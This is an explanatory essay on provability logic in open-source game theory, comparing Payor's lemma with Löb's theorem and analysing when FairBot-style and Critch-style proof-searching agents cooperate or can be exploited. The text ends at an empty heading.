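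The number four depends partly on where the definitions are assumed to hold, and three levels are enough if the definitions of both FairBots and of L hold at the starting world as well as at the worlds below it. Suppose the first FairBot defects at the starting world, so x is false there. If L is true at that world, then □L must be false, so L is false at some world one level down. By L's definition, □L is true and x is false at that second world. The FairBots' definitions then give a third world, one level further down, where x is again false. L is true at the third world because □L is true at the second, so □L is false at the third, and L must be false at a fourth world, three levels below the start. But by transitivity the fourth world is visible from the second, where □L is true, so L must also be true at the fourth, which is a contradiction. If L is false at the starting world, the contradiction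 comes one level sooner.

The gap between three levels and two is smaller, but the FairBot argument still differs in kind. It splits into cases according to whether L is true, and it requires transitivity to carry □L down two levels. In the proof of Payor's lemma, what holds at each world follows directly from what holds at the one before.

### Where the hypotheses coincide and where they come apart

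Payor's hypothesis is stronger than Löb's. Lines 1 to 4 of his proof derive □x → x, the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, from □(□x → x) → x. Löb's theorem would then give x immediately. The stronger hypothesis lets Payor finish without it, because applying necessitation to line 4 gives □(□x → x), and x follows by the original hypothesis.

For provability in PA, the extra strength makes no difference. Line 2 of the proof is □x → □(□x → x), and Löb's theorem in its GL form is the converse, □(□x → x) → □x. Demski puts the two together in *Comparing Payor and Löb* to get

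GL ⊢ □x ↔ □(□x → x).

Since □(□x → x) is provably equivalent to □x, substituting the second for the first turns Payor's hypothesis into Löb's. The two results therefore apply to the same sentences of arithmetic. Their converses also hold, as Demski notes, because a proof of x immediately gives a proof of either hypothesis. The equivalence also means that a program that cooperates exactly when □(□x → x) cooperates exactly when □x. Searching for a proof of the conditional instead of x gives a simpler proof that programs cooperate, but doesn't let them cooperate in any additional matches.

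The equivalence depends on Löb's theorem, so it can fail in logics weaker than GL. Take three worlds u, v and w, where the only arrows go from u to v and from v to w. Let x be false at v and w. Since x is false at w, □x is false at v, so □x → x is true at v. The only arrow from u goes to v, so □(□x → x) is true at u. But □x is false at u because x is false at v, so □(□x → x) → □x is false at u.

This frame has no endless chains, and it fails to satisfy the formula only because it isn't transitive. But if □x → x is true at *every* world of a frame with no endless chains, so is x, because the backwards induction doesn't use transitivity. In the example, □x → x is false at w, because no world is visible from w and □x is therefore true there. *Constructive Provability Logic* (2012) makes the same distinction, for a logic with stricter standards of proof than classical logic, between the axiom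 □(□x → x) → □x, which requires transitivity, and the rule for inferring x from □x → x, which does not.

The table shows what holds when the only restriction on a frame is the one in the first column.

| Restriction on the arrows | Is □(□x → x) → □x always true? | If □x → x is true at every world, is x? | If □(□x → x) → x is true at every world, is x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive, no endless chains (GL) | yes | yes | yes |
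| No endless chains | not always | yes | yes |
| Transitive (K4) | not always | not always | yes |
| None (K) | not always | not always | yes |

Löb's rule fails most completely where every world is visible from itself. If □x is true at such a world, x is true there too, so □x → x holds for every x. This is also the case when □ stands for knowledge, since nobody can know something false. If Löb's rule applied to knowledge, every sentence would be true, including 0 = 1.

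Payor's lemma remains valid in these frames, but it is trivial. Since □x → x is true everywhere, so is □(□x → x), and the hypothesis □(□x → x) → x is equivalent to x. The lemma then says only that x is provable if x is provable. A program that used □(□x → x) as its test for cooperating would cooperate with every opponent, even DefectBot. Because the lemma holds in K, we can use it with many kinds of box, but for each kind we still have to check that the test distinguishes cooperators from defectors.

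### How much shorter the proof is

Critch calls the new approach roughly three times as efficient as approaches that use Löb's theorem, based on his count of 6 lines against 18. The ratio is a reasonable rough estimate, but it depends on what each count includes, and the 18 lines include a proof of Löb's theorem itself.

The six lines prove the lemma. Critch takes three more to get from the agents' definitions to the conclusion that the whole group cooperates, and the last of these applies the lemma. In the notation used here, proving Löb's theorem takes ten lines, and applying it to two FairBots takes another five. The new proof therefore takes 9 lines in total and the old one 15, so the new one is shorter by two fifths rather than two thirds.

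Payor's lemma doesn't shorten the proof if Löb's theorem can be cited without proving it. Levine then needs only two steps to show that FairBots cooperate, and applying Payor's lemma takes at least as many.

Payor's proof is shorter than Löb's almost entirely because it needs less preparatory work. In *Löb's Lemma*, Critch recommends proving the steps of Löb's proof that don't use the hypothesis □x → x as a separate result. In the ten-line version, the first six lines establish □L → □x without the hypothesis, and only the last four depend on what the programs do. Payor's proof has two lines of preparation, followed by four that state and use its hypothesis. A mathematician can do the preparatory work on L in Löb's proof once and then reuse it for any x.

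The number of lines in a modal proof is also an imperfect measure of the proof's length in PA. Internal necessitation takes up only one line of Löb's proof but relies on a long verification, which Payor's proof avoids. Payor's proof still uses necessitation, though, and each use requires PA to check the code of an entire earlier proof. The ratio of 6 to 18 is therefore a poor guide to how large a symbol limit a program needs to find the proof.

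## Critch's theorem on group cooperation

Payor's lemma concerns one sentence and one box. Critch applies it to a group by taking the sentence to be E, "everyone in the group cooperates", and by combining the members' proof systems into a single box. He states the theorem for three agents, A, B and C, so E is A ∧ B ∧ C. (C is an agent here, not the action.)

### Three agents with three theories

Agent A searches for proofs in a theory T_A, which contains all the axioms of PA and perhaps some others. B and C search in theories T_B and T_C of the same kind. Let □_A x mean that T_A proves x, and similarly for B and C. Let □_E x stand for □_A x ∧ □_B x ∧ □_C x, which means that all three theories prove x. A's program is then

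```
def A(others):
    if T_A proves "if T_A, T_B and T_C all prove E, then E":
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

B and C run the same test in their own theories. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch explains that each agent checks that the group is trustworthy in a certain way before joining it. The code gives us three conditionals, and the theorem follows from them.

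1. ⊢ □_A(□_E E → E) → A
2. ⊢ □_B(□_E E → E) → B
3. ⊢ □_C(□_E E → E) → C
4. ⊢ □_E(□_E E → E) → (A ∧ B ∧ C), from lines 1 to 3. If all three theories prove the conditional, all three searches succeed.
5. ⊢ □_E(□_E E → E) → E, by the definition of E.
6. ⊢ E, by Payor's lemma with E as x and □_E as the box.

Line 6 is valid only if □_E obeys the two rules that the lemma uses. For necessitation, suppose PA proves x. Each of the three theories contains PA, so the same proof works in each. PA can verify this by calculation, so ⊢ □_E x. For distributivity, suppose all three theories prove both x → y and x. Then each theory also proves y by modus ponens, so □_E y holds, and PA can prove this implication. Both arguments treat the theories separately, so the theories don't need to agree on anything beyond PA.

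As with FairBots, none of the theories has to be sound. Since PA proves E, it also proves □_E E → E, so each agent finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates.

The argument works for a group of any size. With a hundred agents there would be a hundred conditionals in place of the first three lines, but the last three lines would stay the same.

### What the theories have in common

□_E abbreviates three claims about three theories. Critch points out that it also describes provability in a single theory if each agent's theory adds only finitely many axioms to PA. Let a be the conjunction of the axioms that T_A adds, and define b and c likewise for the other two theories. This single theory is PA with the extra axiom a ∨ b ∨ c.

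This is because PA together with a ∨ b ∨ c proves x exactly when PA proves (a ∨ b ∨ c) → x. PA proves that implication exactly when it proves a → x, b → x and c → x, that is, when all three theories prove x.

For example, let T_A be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, let T_B be PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and let T_C be PA. T_A and T_B contradict each other, but the disjunction of their extra axioms is a tautology, so the common theory is PA. By the theorem, the three agents that use these theories cooperate.

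The construction needs a change if a theory adds infinitely many axioms, such as PA with the consistency of PA, of PA+1, of PA+2 and so on. An infinite conjunction is not a sentence of arithmetic, so there is no single sentence a to put into the disjunction. A reader of Critch's post suggested giving the common theory infinitely many axioms instead, one for every choice of finitely many axioms from each of the three theories. Each of these axioms joins the three resulting conjunctions by "or". This is enough because any proof uses only finitely many axioms.

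Each of the disjunctions is a theorem of all three theories, so anything that follows from them is too. Another reader had worried that a proof could mix axioms from different theories and prove too much, but later withdrew the objection. The theorem doesn't depend on the common theory, since □_E obeys the two rules without it, but the common theory does matter for the agents' safety.

### Other designs for a group

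A more obvious design would extend FairBot's test to the group. A cooperates if T_A proves B ∧ C, B cooperates if T_B proves A ∧ C, and C cooperates if T_C proves A ∧ B. Critch says that these agents also cooperate, but that the proof involves much more nesting, with A reasoning about B's reasoning about C's reasoning. To show that B and C cooperate, A would have to show that each finds a proof about the other two agents. Following these dependencies outwards gives two proofs at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third.

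Löb's theorem avoids this expansion. If all three theories prove E, then each proves that the other two agents cooperate, so all three agents cooperate. This gives ⊢ □_E E → E. Löb's theorem holds for □_E as well, because □_E also obeys internal necessitation. PA can check the three proofs because they are finite texts. Hence ⊢ E. This derivation is as short as Critch's if we cite Löb's theorem, so the extra nesting is a disadvantage only if we want to avoid using the theorem. An advantage of the FairBot design is that A's code doesn't have to specify which theories B and C use, although it does have to refer to B and C.

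Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), a follow-up to Critch's post, gives two further designs, both with one shared theory. In one of them, each agent tries to prove that the others will cooperate if its own cooperation is provable. A cooperates if □(□A → B ∧ C), and the conditions for B and C have the same form. Payor's proof removes one agent at a time:

1. Assume □C. Then A only needs a proof of □A → B, because a proof of C is already available. Similarly, B only needs a proof of □B → A.
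2. A and B now form a group of two with the same kind of condition, and such a pair cooperates.
3. This shows that □C → A ∧ B, which is the sentence C wants to prove. So C cooperates, and provably.
4. With □C established, A and B cooperate too.

Each further member adds another round to this induction, and Payor concedes that it isn't the easiest thing to see.

The other design gives the choice to a separate process X that every member trusts. Each agent cooperates if □X, and X activates exactly when □(□X → A ∧ B ∧ C). The agents' code gives ⊢ □X → A ∧ B ∧ C, so X finds its proof and activates. Its activation is then provable, so everyone cooperates. Payor calls this the cleanest approach he knows for groups, but he warns that it is prone to manipulation if the central verification is unreliable, and he doesn't clearly prefer it. Critch's design is almost as simple without a separate process,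 because all the agents search for a proof of the same sentence.

### What the theorem leaves open about safety

Critch describes the agents in his theorem as unexploitable. For a group, let this mean that an agent never cooperates while another member defects. The theorem's assumptions don't guarantee this. Line 1 gives a condition under which A cooperates, but leaves open what A does otherwise. CooperateBot satisfies line 1, since a conditional with a true second half is true. The theorem therefore applies to a group of one CooperateBot and two agents of Critch's kind, and correctly predicts that all three cooperate. If a DefectBot replaces one of the other two agents, the CooperateBot still cooperates.

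To be safe, A must cooperate *exactly when* its search succeeds:

⊢ A ↔ □_A(□_E E → E).

The program above has this property because it defects if it finds no proof. Suppose also that all three agents use the same theory, so that one box □ replaces the four. Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, as Demski observed in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, and the condition becomes

⊢ A ↔ □E.

If the shared theory is sound, A cooperates only if E is true, that is, only if everyone cooperates, so A is unexploitable. The shared theory can be much stronger than PA. *The Modal Logic of Provability and Forcing* (2023) uses the same logic, GL, for provability in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

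This argument depends on Löb's theorem. In the one-world Kripke model that allowed two FairBots to defect, A's condition becomes A ↔ (E → E), so A cooperates whatever the others do. The other rules and □x → x all hold in that model, so they aren't enough to prove that A is unexploitable. Critch says that Payor's lemma allows the construction of unexploitable agents without Löb's theorem. For this group condition, we can construct the agents and prove that they cooperate without Löb's theorem, but we need it to prove that they are unexploitable.

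### One defector

If a DefectBot replaces C, while A and B keep the exact condition and the shared theory, the theory refutes E. This makes □E equivalent to □⊥, as in FairBot's match against DefectBot. If the theory is consistent, A and B both defect, so a single defector ends cooperation for the whole group.

Whether a designer gains by submitting such a program depends on the payoffs. In the two-player table, each player in effect starts with 1, gains 2 if the other cooperates, and loses 1 by cooperating. The table below applies the same rule to three players, each of whom gains 2 for every other player who cooperates.

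| A player's own action | Both others cooperate | One other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Defection is again better by one unit in every column, but all three get 4 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. If A and B always cooperated, C's designer would gain by switching to a DefectBot, which would get 5, but against Critch's agents the DefectBot gets 1.

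No designer can do better by submitting a different program. Suppose C's designer submits some program Z. A and B have the same condition, □E with Z in the third place, so they act alike. If they cooperate, then by soundness Z cooperates too and gets 4. If they defect, Z gets at most 1. The three agents therefore form a program equilibrium.

Two designers also can't both gain by deviating together. The remaining agent cooperates only if everyone does, so unless all three cooperate, neither deviator can get more than 3. Deviating as a trio doesn't help, since no outcome gives all three players more than 4. Barasz and colleagues mention work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on *strong equilibria*, which are safe from coalitions of defectors in this way.

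The deterrent lowers the other players' payoffs if someone defects anyway, perhaps because of a bug. If C defects, A and B get 1 each, but they would get 2 each if they cooperated despite C. The loss grows with the size of the group. With a hundred players and one defector, the other 99 each get 1 because they all defect, but they would each get 196 if they all cooperated. A group that tolerated one defector would avoid this loss, but then each designer would want their program to be the one that defects, since it would get 5 instead of 4 in the three-player game.

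### Cooperating because no proof exists

The sentence □_E E → E is also true if □_E E is false, because a conditional with a false first half is true. One reader of Critch's post pointed out that an agent would therefore cooperate if it could prove that no argument for E is accepted by all three theories, in other words, that the group can't verify its own cooperation. Another reader called this property selfless and self-destructive, and asked why any agent would adopt it.

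The objection also raises a problem for the informal reading of the condition. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads □x → x as saying that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. By this definition, a group that never verifies anything is trustworthy whatever its members do.

The reply in the comments was that an agent can never find such a proof, and for a shared theory this is correct. Everything follows from a contradiction, so ⊢ □⊥ → □E. Reversing the implication gives

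⊢ ¬□E → ¬□⊥.

If the shared theory proved ¬□E, it would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory can't do that. In a group with a DefectBot, E has no proof, and a mathematician can see this from outside the theory. But A can't prove it in the shared theory, so A's search fails and A defects.

The reply relies on □ covering proofs of every length. As one commenter noted, a theory can prove that a sentence has no proof up to some fixed size. The reply also relies on the agents having the same theory, which Critch's theorem doesn't require.

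### Exploitation when the theories differ

In a group of two, let A be an agent that has the exact condition and searches for proofs in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Let B be a DefectBot. B doesn't need a theory, but A's code has to name one for it. We can suppose that it names PA, perhaps because PA is the default or because B searches for a proof in PA and then defects regardless of the result. Then □_A is provability in PA+1, □_B is provability in PA, and E is A ∧ B.

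1. ⊢ ¬E, because B's code makes it defect.
2. ⊢ □_E E → □_B E, by the definition of □_E.
3. ⊢ □_B E → □_B ⊥, from line 1 by weak distributivity.
4. ⊢ ¬□_B ⊥ → ¬□_E E, from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA+1 ⊢ ¬□_B ⊥. **This is the extra axiom of PA+1.**
6. PA+1 ⊢ ¬□_E E, from lines 4 and 5.
7. PA+1 ⊢ □_E E → E, since the first half of the conditional is false.

Line 7 is the sentence that A is searching for. A therefore cooperates and gets 0, while the DefectBot gets 3.

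The agents can be exploited even with the exact condition and sound theories. A hasn't proved anything false. If PA is sound, so is PA+1, and the conditional in line 7 is true. This doesn't contradict Critch's theorem either, because the theorem assumes that every member satisfies the cooperation condition, and DefectBot doesn't.

Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only stops a theory from proving its *own* consistency. To show that not all the theories prove E, A only needs to show that one of them doesn't, and it can do this for a theory weaker than its own.

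If PA proves that some member defects, then E is equivalent to ⊥, and □_E E → E is equivalent to ¬□_E ⊥, the consistency of the common theory. A therefore cooperates with the defector exactly when T_A proves that the common theory is consistent. With PA+1 and PA, the common theory is PA. When the agents' theories belong to a series in which each contains the previous one, the common theory is the weakest of them, so only agents with stronger theories are at risk.

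This table applies the rule to the three-player game. B is a DefectBot in every row, and the payoffs are in the order A, B, C.

| A's theory | B's theory | C's theory | Who cooperates | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | PA | nobody | 1, 1, 1 |
| PA+1 | PA | PA | A | 0, 3, 3 |
| PA+1 | PA | PA+1 | A and C | 2, 5, 2 |
| PA+1 | PA+1 | PA+1 | nobody | 1, 1, 1 |

In the third row the DefectBot gets 5, more than the 4 it would get if everyone cooperated, so an agent now gains by deviating alone. This can happen even to a group that starts with a single shared theory. Suppose three agents all use PA+1 and each reads the others' theories from their code. B's designer can then move the group from mutual cooperation to the third row by replacing B with a DefectBot that names PA as its theory. A and C would be just as vulnerable if they reasoned in ZFC, since ZFC proves that PA is consistent.

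The FairBot design doesn't have this weakness. An agent that cooperates exactly when T_A proves B ∧ C is unexploitable for any sound T_A, however strong. But a stronger theory affects what others can prove about the agent. A commenter on the 2026 essay *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that a FairBot searching in PA+1 is not equivalent to one searching in PA. PA+1 proves that the ordinary FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it can't prove this of the FairBot that uses PA+1, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. Both FairBots still defect against DefectBot if their theories are sound.

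We can repair Critch's agents by having each use its own theory in both places, so that A's condition becomes □_A(□_A E → E). By Löb's theorem this is equivalent to □_A E, so A is safe if T_A is sound. Agents with different theories still cooperate under this rule, because if all three theories prove E, then all three conditions hold. This gives ⊢ □_E E → E, and ⊢ E follows by Löb's theorem for □_E. But the agents no longer search for proofs of the same sentence, so we can't combine their conditions into the hypothesis of Payor's lemma the way lines 4 and 5 of Critch's proof do.

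Alternatively, the designers can agree on one theory and have every program use it for every box, even if a new opponent's code names a different one. Critch's short proof then applies unchanged, and a defector can't weaken the common theory. However, the designers can no longer use different theories, which the FairBot design allows.

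## The two-player version and its equivalence to FairBot

Payor's induction for three agents reduces the group to a pair and relies on that pair cooperating. Each member of the pair searches for a proof that if its own cooperation is provable, its opponent cooperates. With A for the agent's cooperation and B for its opponent's, the definition is

⊢ A ↔ □(□A → B).

We can call a program of this kind a *Payor agent*.

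```
def PayorAgent(opponent):
    if PA proves "if PA proves PayorAgent(opponent) = C,
                  then opponent(PayorAgent) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Critch's condition for a group of two has A ∧ B on both sides of the inner arrow. The Payor agent's condition has only the agent's own provable cooperation before the arrow and only its opponent's cooperation after it.

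### Two Payor agents

Suppose the opponent is a Payor agent too, perhaps in another programming language, so that ⊢ B ↔ □(□B → A).

1. ⊢ B → (□A → B). This is a tautology.
2. ⊢ □B → □(□A → B), from line 1 by weak distributivity.
3. ⊢ □B → A, from line 2 and A's definition.
4. ⊢ □(□B → A), from line 3 by necessitation.
5. ⊢ B, from line 4 and B's definition.
6. ⊢ □B, by necessitation, and so ⊢ A, by line 3.

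If PA proves that B cooperates, it also proves the weaker claim that B cooperates if □A, so A cooperates. PA can prove from A's code that A cooperates whenever B's cooperation is provable. B cooperates if PA proves this about A, so B cooperates, and therefore A does too.

The proof stays within K and uses only the half of each definition that says when an agent cooperates. It also works for other opponents, because line 3 is the only fact about A needed to show that B cooperates. A Payor agent therefore cooperates with any program that provably cooperates when the Payor agent's cooperation is provable. FairBot meets this condition by definition, and CooperateBot meets it because it always cooperates.

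### Payor's other constructions

In his follow-up post of March 2023, Payor reached this condition by correcting a simpler one, in which an agent searches for a proof of A → B ("if I cooperate, so does my opponent"). If the opponent is a FairBot, which cooperates if □A, PA must prove A → □A in order to prove A → B. It can do so if the agent cooperates *only* when □(A → B), because the agent's cooperation is then equivalent to the existence of a proof, and whatever is provable is provably provable. This gives A → □A → B, so the agent finds its proof.

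The argument fails if A might also cooperate for a reason that PA cannot verify, such as the failure of some other proof search. Payor thought this shouldn't matter if A also has a verifiable reason. Replacing A with □A in the condition fixes this. The agent then searches for a proof of □A → B, which it finds immediately because this is FairBot's rule for cooperating. Payor called this the cleanest two-agent construction he knew.

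He still felt that the condition should refer to its own success rather than to A's action, so he also tried moving the test into a separate process X. A cooperates if □X, the FairBot B cooperates if □A, and X ↔ □(X → B). If X activates, then PA proves that it does, and also proves that it proves this. A's cooperation is therefore provable, so B cooperates. This reasoning establishes X → B, so X activates. The trusted leader in Payor's group design is the same device with more followers.

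At the end of the post, Payor noticed that a sentence X satisfying ⊢ X ↔ □(X → x) could also be used to prove Löb's theorem, whose hypothesis is ⊢ □x → x.

1. ⊢ X → □X, by internal necessitation, because X is equivalent to a provability claim.
2. ⊢ X → (□X → □x), by distributivity.
3. ⊢ X → x, from lines 1 and 2 and the assumption.
4. ⊢ X, from line 3 by necessitation, and so ⊢ x.

Here X serves the same purpose as the auxiliary sentence L. Payor had hoped his constructions would extend to cases that Löb's theorem doesn't cover, but he now wrote that he was confused about whether they did. In a later note he again thought they were better founded than the approach using Löb's theorem, but said he had no good explanation for why.

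His doubt is justified for the construction with X, because its proof needs internal necessitation and a self-referential sentence in addition to the players' own actions. The proof for two Payor agents needs neither, but the Payor agent is equivalent to FairBot.

### The Payor agent is a FairBot

Let the opponent be any program. Lines 1 to 3 above still prove □B → A, because they assume nothing about the opponent's code. Proving the converse takes a few more steps.

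1. ⊢ A → □(□A → B), from the definition.
2. ⊢ □(□A → B) → □□(□A → B), by internal necessitation.
3. ⊢ □□(□A → B) → □A, from the other half of the definition by weak distributivity.
4. ⊢ A → □A, from lines 1 to 3.
5. ⊢ A → □□A, from line 4 and internal necessitation.
6. ⊢ □(□A → B) → (□□A → □B), by distributivity.
7. ⊢ A → □B, from lines 1, 5 and 6.

Together the two halves give ⊢ A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's definition. The derivation uses internal necessitation but not Löb's theorem, so it works in K4.

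Like FairBot, the Payor agent is therefore unexploitable if PA is sound. K4 and soundness are enough to prove this, whereas the proof for Critch's agents required Löb's theorem, even when they shared a theory.

Now start from a program with A ↔ □B and try to show that it satisfies the Payor agent's definition. One half is easy, because □B implies □(□A → B). For the other half, we have to derive A from □(□A → B). After replacing A with □B, this becomes

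□(□□B → B) → □B.

Since □B → □□B, a proof of □□B → B yields a proof of □B → B, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of B. We can't avoid Löb's theorem here. If A and B are both false in the Kripke model with one world accessible from itself, FairBot's definition holds because □B is false. But □A is also false, so □A → B is true, and the Payor agent's definition would make A true.

Two ordinary FairBots thus satisfy the assumptions of the short proof, but showing this requires Löb's theorem. A designer who writes the Payor agent's test into the code avoids this step, and the programs still act exactly as FairBots do.

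*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, from March 2026, treated a "Payorian FairBot" and the "Löbian" one as different agents. On 18 July, its author, who uses the pseudonym transhumanist atom understander, published a sequel called *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. In August, the essay *Is there only one FairBot?* gave a quick way to check the equivalence. It substitutes □B for A in the Payor agent's definition, verifies that the result is a theorem of GL, and concludes from the uniqueness of fixed points that A ↔ □B. The same check shows that a definition Slepnev once gave also describes FairBot.

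The table compares three definitions that all describe FairBot. The last two columns give the weakest of the logics K, K4 and GL that proves each direction of A ↔ □B. The agent in the last row cooperates exactly when PA proves that both players will make the same move.

| Definition | □B → A | A → □B |
|---|---|---|
| A ↔ □(□A → B) | K | K4 |
| A ↔ □(A → B) | K | K4 |
| A ↔ □(A ↔ B) | GL | K4 |

Even against CooperateBot, we need Löb's theorem to prove that the agent that checks for matching actions cooperates. Because CooperateBot always cooperates, B is provable, and the agent's definition reduces to A ↔ □A, which is Henkin's sentence.

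### Is FairBot the only agent of its kind?

So many definitions led back to FairBot that the August essay asked whether there was any alternative. It suggested that every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself might be FairBot. (A rank-0 agent consults no third programs.)

A commenter who had worked on the question with Anthropic's model Claude replied that this is true for definitions with at most one level of boxes. Such an agent's action can depend only on whether PA proves B, whether PA proves ¬B, and whether PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA is sound. If PA proves ¬B, a safe agent has to defect, since the opponent will. It also has to defect if PA proves neither, because the opponent might be the program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, which defects although PA can't prove that it does. So a safe agent can cooperate only if PA proves B. Its definition can specify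 either action for that case and either action for the case where PA is inconsistent, which leaves four possibilities.

| Definition | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|
| A ↔ ⊥ | defects |
| A ↔ □⊥ | defects |
| A ↔ □B ∧ ¬□⊥ | defects |
| A ↔ □B | cooperates |

The condition □B ∧ ¬□⊥ differs in truth value from FairBot's □B only if PA is inconsistent, but the added clause prevents an agent with this condition from cooperating with a copy of itself. Each copy would need a proof in PA that the other cooperates, and PA could then prove its own consistency.

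With two levels of boxes, the suggestion fails. The commenter's counterexample is

⊢ A ↔ □□B.

This agent cooperates if PA proves that PA proves B. It is unexploitable because PA is sound. If □□B is true, then □B is true, and so B is true. The agent also cooperates with itself. If PA proves that both copies cooperate, then it proves that it proves this, so both cooperate. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both copies cooperate.

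If PA+1 is consistent, FairBot and the new agent both defect against DefectBot, but PA+1 can prove this only for FairBot. The new agent cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □□⊥ holds, so PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to show that the new agent defects. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with FairBot but defects against the new agent, which also defects, so each gets a payoff of 1. Adding more boxes gives infinitely many further counterexamples.

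transhumanist atom understander replied that the new agent is unexploitable but not provably so in PA+1. That is correct, but it doesn't single out FairBot, since PA+1 can't prove that FairBot is safe against every opponent either. Let the opponent be the program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, so that B ↔ □⊥. FairBot then cooperates exactly when □□⊥, and the claim that it is safe becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. In PA+1, where ¬□⊥ is an axiom, that amounts to the consistency of PA+1. What PA+1 can prove for FairBot and not for the new agent is the outcome against DefectBot.

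Two programs can also act alike in every match and still differ in how easily they can be exploited. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two always choose the same action. But if an opponent cooperates only with programs whose code matches FairBot's exactly, JustBot cooperates with it and gets 0, while FairBot gets 2. No modal agent can exploit JustBot in this way, because modal agents treat programs alike if PA proves that they behave alike. The Payor agent doesn't have JustBot's weakness, because the B in its definition is about how the opponent treats the Payor agent itself.

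### Why rank-0 agents cannot exploit CooperateBot

None of these definitions fixes FairBot's main fault, which is that it gets 2 from CooperateBot when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues proved that no rank-0 agent can both get 3 from CooperateBot and achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot.

Let X be a rank-0 agent defined by A ↔ φ(A, B), where A and B occur in φ only inside boxes. The definition can mention X's own action, as the Payor agent's does, because the fixed-point theorem lets us solve for A. Suppose X and FairBot cooperate with each other.

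1. ⊢ A, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X does.
2. ⊢ □A, by necessitation.
3. ⊢ B, since FairBot's definition is B ↔ □A.
4. ⊢ A ↔ φ(A, ⊤), because B is provably equivalent to ⊤.

Let A′ be the sentence that X cooperates with CooperateBot. CooperateBot's action is also provably equivalent to ⊤, so ⊢ A′ ↔ φ(A′, ⊤). This is the equation in line 4, and its solution is unique, so ⊢ A ↔ A′. Since ⊢ A, X also cooperates with CooperateBot.

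X's action depends on its opponent only through what PA can prove about B, and PA proves B outright in both matches. Nothing in X's definition reflects the fact that FairBot would have defected against a defector. PrudentBot gets this information by checking what its opponent does against DefectBot.

### SharkBot and a Payor-style PrudentBot

To a commenter under the March 2026 essay, the choice of DefectBot as a test case seemed arbitrary. What a prudent agent cares about is whether its opponent would defect against *it* if it defected. The commenter proposed SharkBot, which adds a condition to the Payor agent's test:

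A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ ◇(□¬A → ¬B).

The added condition is that PA can't refute the claim "if I provably defect, my opponent defects". The commenter was fairly sure that SharkBot would cooperate with itself and with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. SharkBot consults no third program, so by the theorem it can't do all three.

SharkBot defects against CooperateBot, but it fails against the other two. An inconsistent PA would refute every sentence, so any sentence that begins with ◇ implies that PA is consistent. SharkBot's cooperation therefore implies ¬□⊥, and PA can't prove that SharkBot cooperates. Without that proof, FairBot defects. SharkBot still cooperates, because □A → B is FairBot's rule, and the added condition could fail only if PA proved that FairBot cooperates. So SharkBot gets 0 and FairBot gets 3.

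Two SharkBots both defect. To cooperate, a SharkBot would need a proof of □A → B. Since □⊥ implies □A, this would give a proof of □⊥ → B. But when the opponent is also a SharkBot, B implies ¬□⊥, so PA would have proved its own consistency. A commenter in the thread had suspected that this approach might have trouble cooperating with itself.

Another reader preferred SharkBot because it cooperates by default if it runs out of computing time during the second test, instead of assuming that it can get away with defecting. In such a version, ◇ would stand for the failure of a limited search. Other programs can verify that failure, so the objection from Gödel's theorem doesn't carry over directly.

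The essay's author proposed a PrudentBot "in the Payorian spirit", which tests both of its own possible actions:

A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ □(□¬A → ¬B).

The agent cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates in response to provable cooperation and defects in response to provable defection. The author later described a problem with this proposal that seemed fatal. To cooperate with FairBot, the agent must prove that FairBot would defect against a provable defector. That proof requires assuming that PA is consistent, and the agent would need this assumption inside the hypothetical match it reasons about, not just outside it.

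If PA is consistent, the agent defects against every opponent, including FairBot and a copy of itself. An inconsistent PA would prove both A and ¬A, so □⊥ implies □A and □¬A. If PA proved both of the agent's conditionals, it would therefore also prove □⊥ → (B ∧ ¬B), which is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. A consistent PA can't prove that claim, so the agent never finds both of the proofs it needs.

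PrudentBot solves the corresponding problem by using PA+1 for its second search, and we can try the same repair here:

A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ □((¬□⊥ ∧ □¬A) → ¬B).

The agent now cooperates with FairBot, so by the theorem it must cooperate with CooperateBot too. In fact, it is again equivalent to FairBot. The first condition gives A → □B, by the same argument as for the Payor agent. Conversely, if □B holds, the first condition is met, and the second only requires a proof that PA, if consistent, doesn't prove ¬A. If A is provable, PA can prove this, so the second condition is met too. A therefore follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem A is true. The second condition provides no information about the opponent because, once the agent provably cooperates, the hypothesis that it provably defects contradicts PA's consistency.

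The author decided to stop writing modal definitions directly and start with an algorithm. One part, the "quant", would work out the consequences of each action, and another, the "manager", would choose an action.

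## What the cooperation condition means as a reason to cooperate

The Payor agent and FairBot act alike in every match, so the outcomes give no reason to prefer one definition. People who prefer Payor's think it better explains why a player would cooperate. Payor writes on his website that he was dissatisfied with cooperation through Löb's theorem as a model of how players choose. He sums up his idea as "cooperate when you can prove your opponents would cooperate if you did".

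Critch is more willing to see Löb's theorem in ordinary life. In *Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation* he asks whether the theorem describes how humans naturally cooperate, and answers "probably sometimes". The theorem doesn't strictly apply to people, since its hypotheses can hold for them while its conclusion fails. But he thinks the reasoning in its proof sometimes occurs to people as an intuition, even if they know no mathematics. He presents this as an opinion, without systematic psychological studies behind it.

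### Trust

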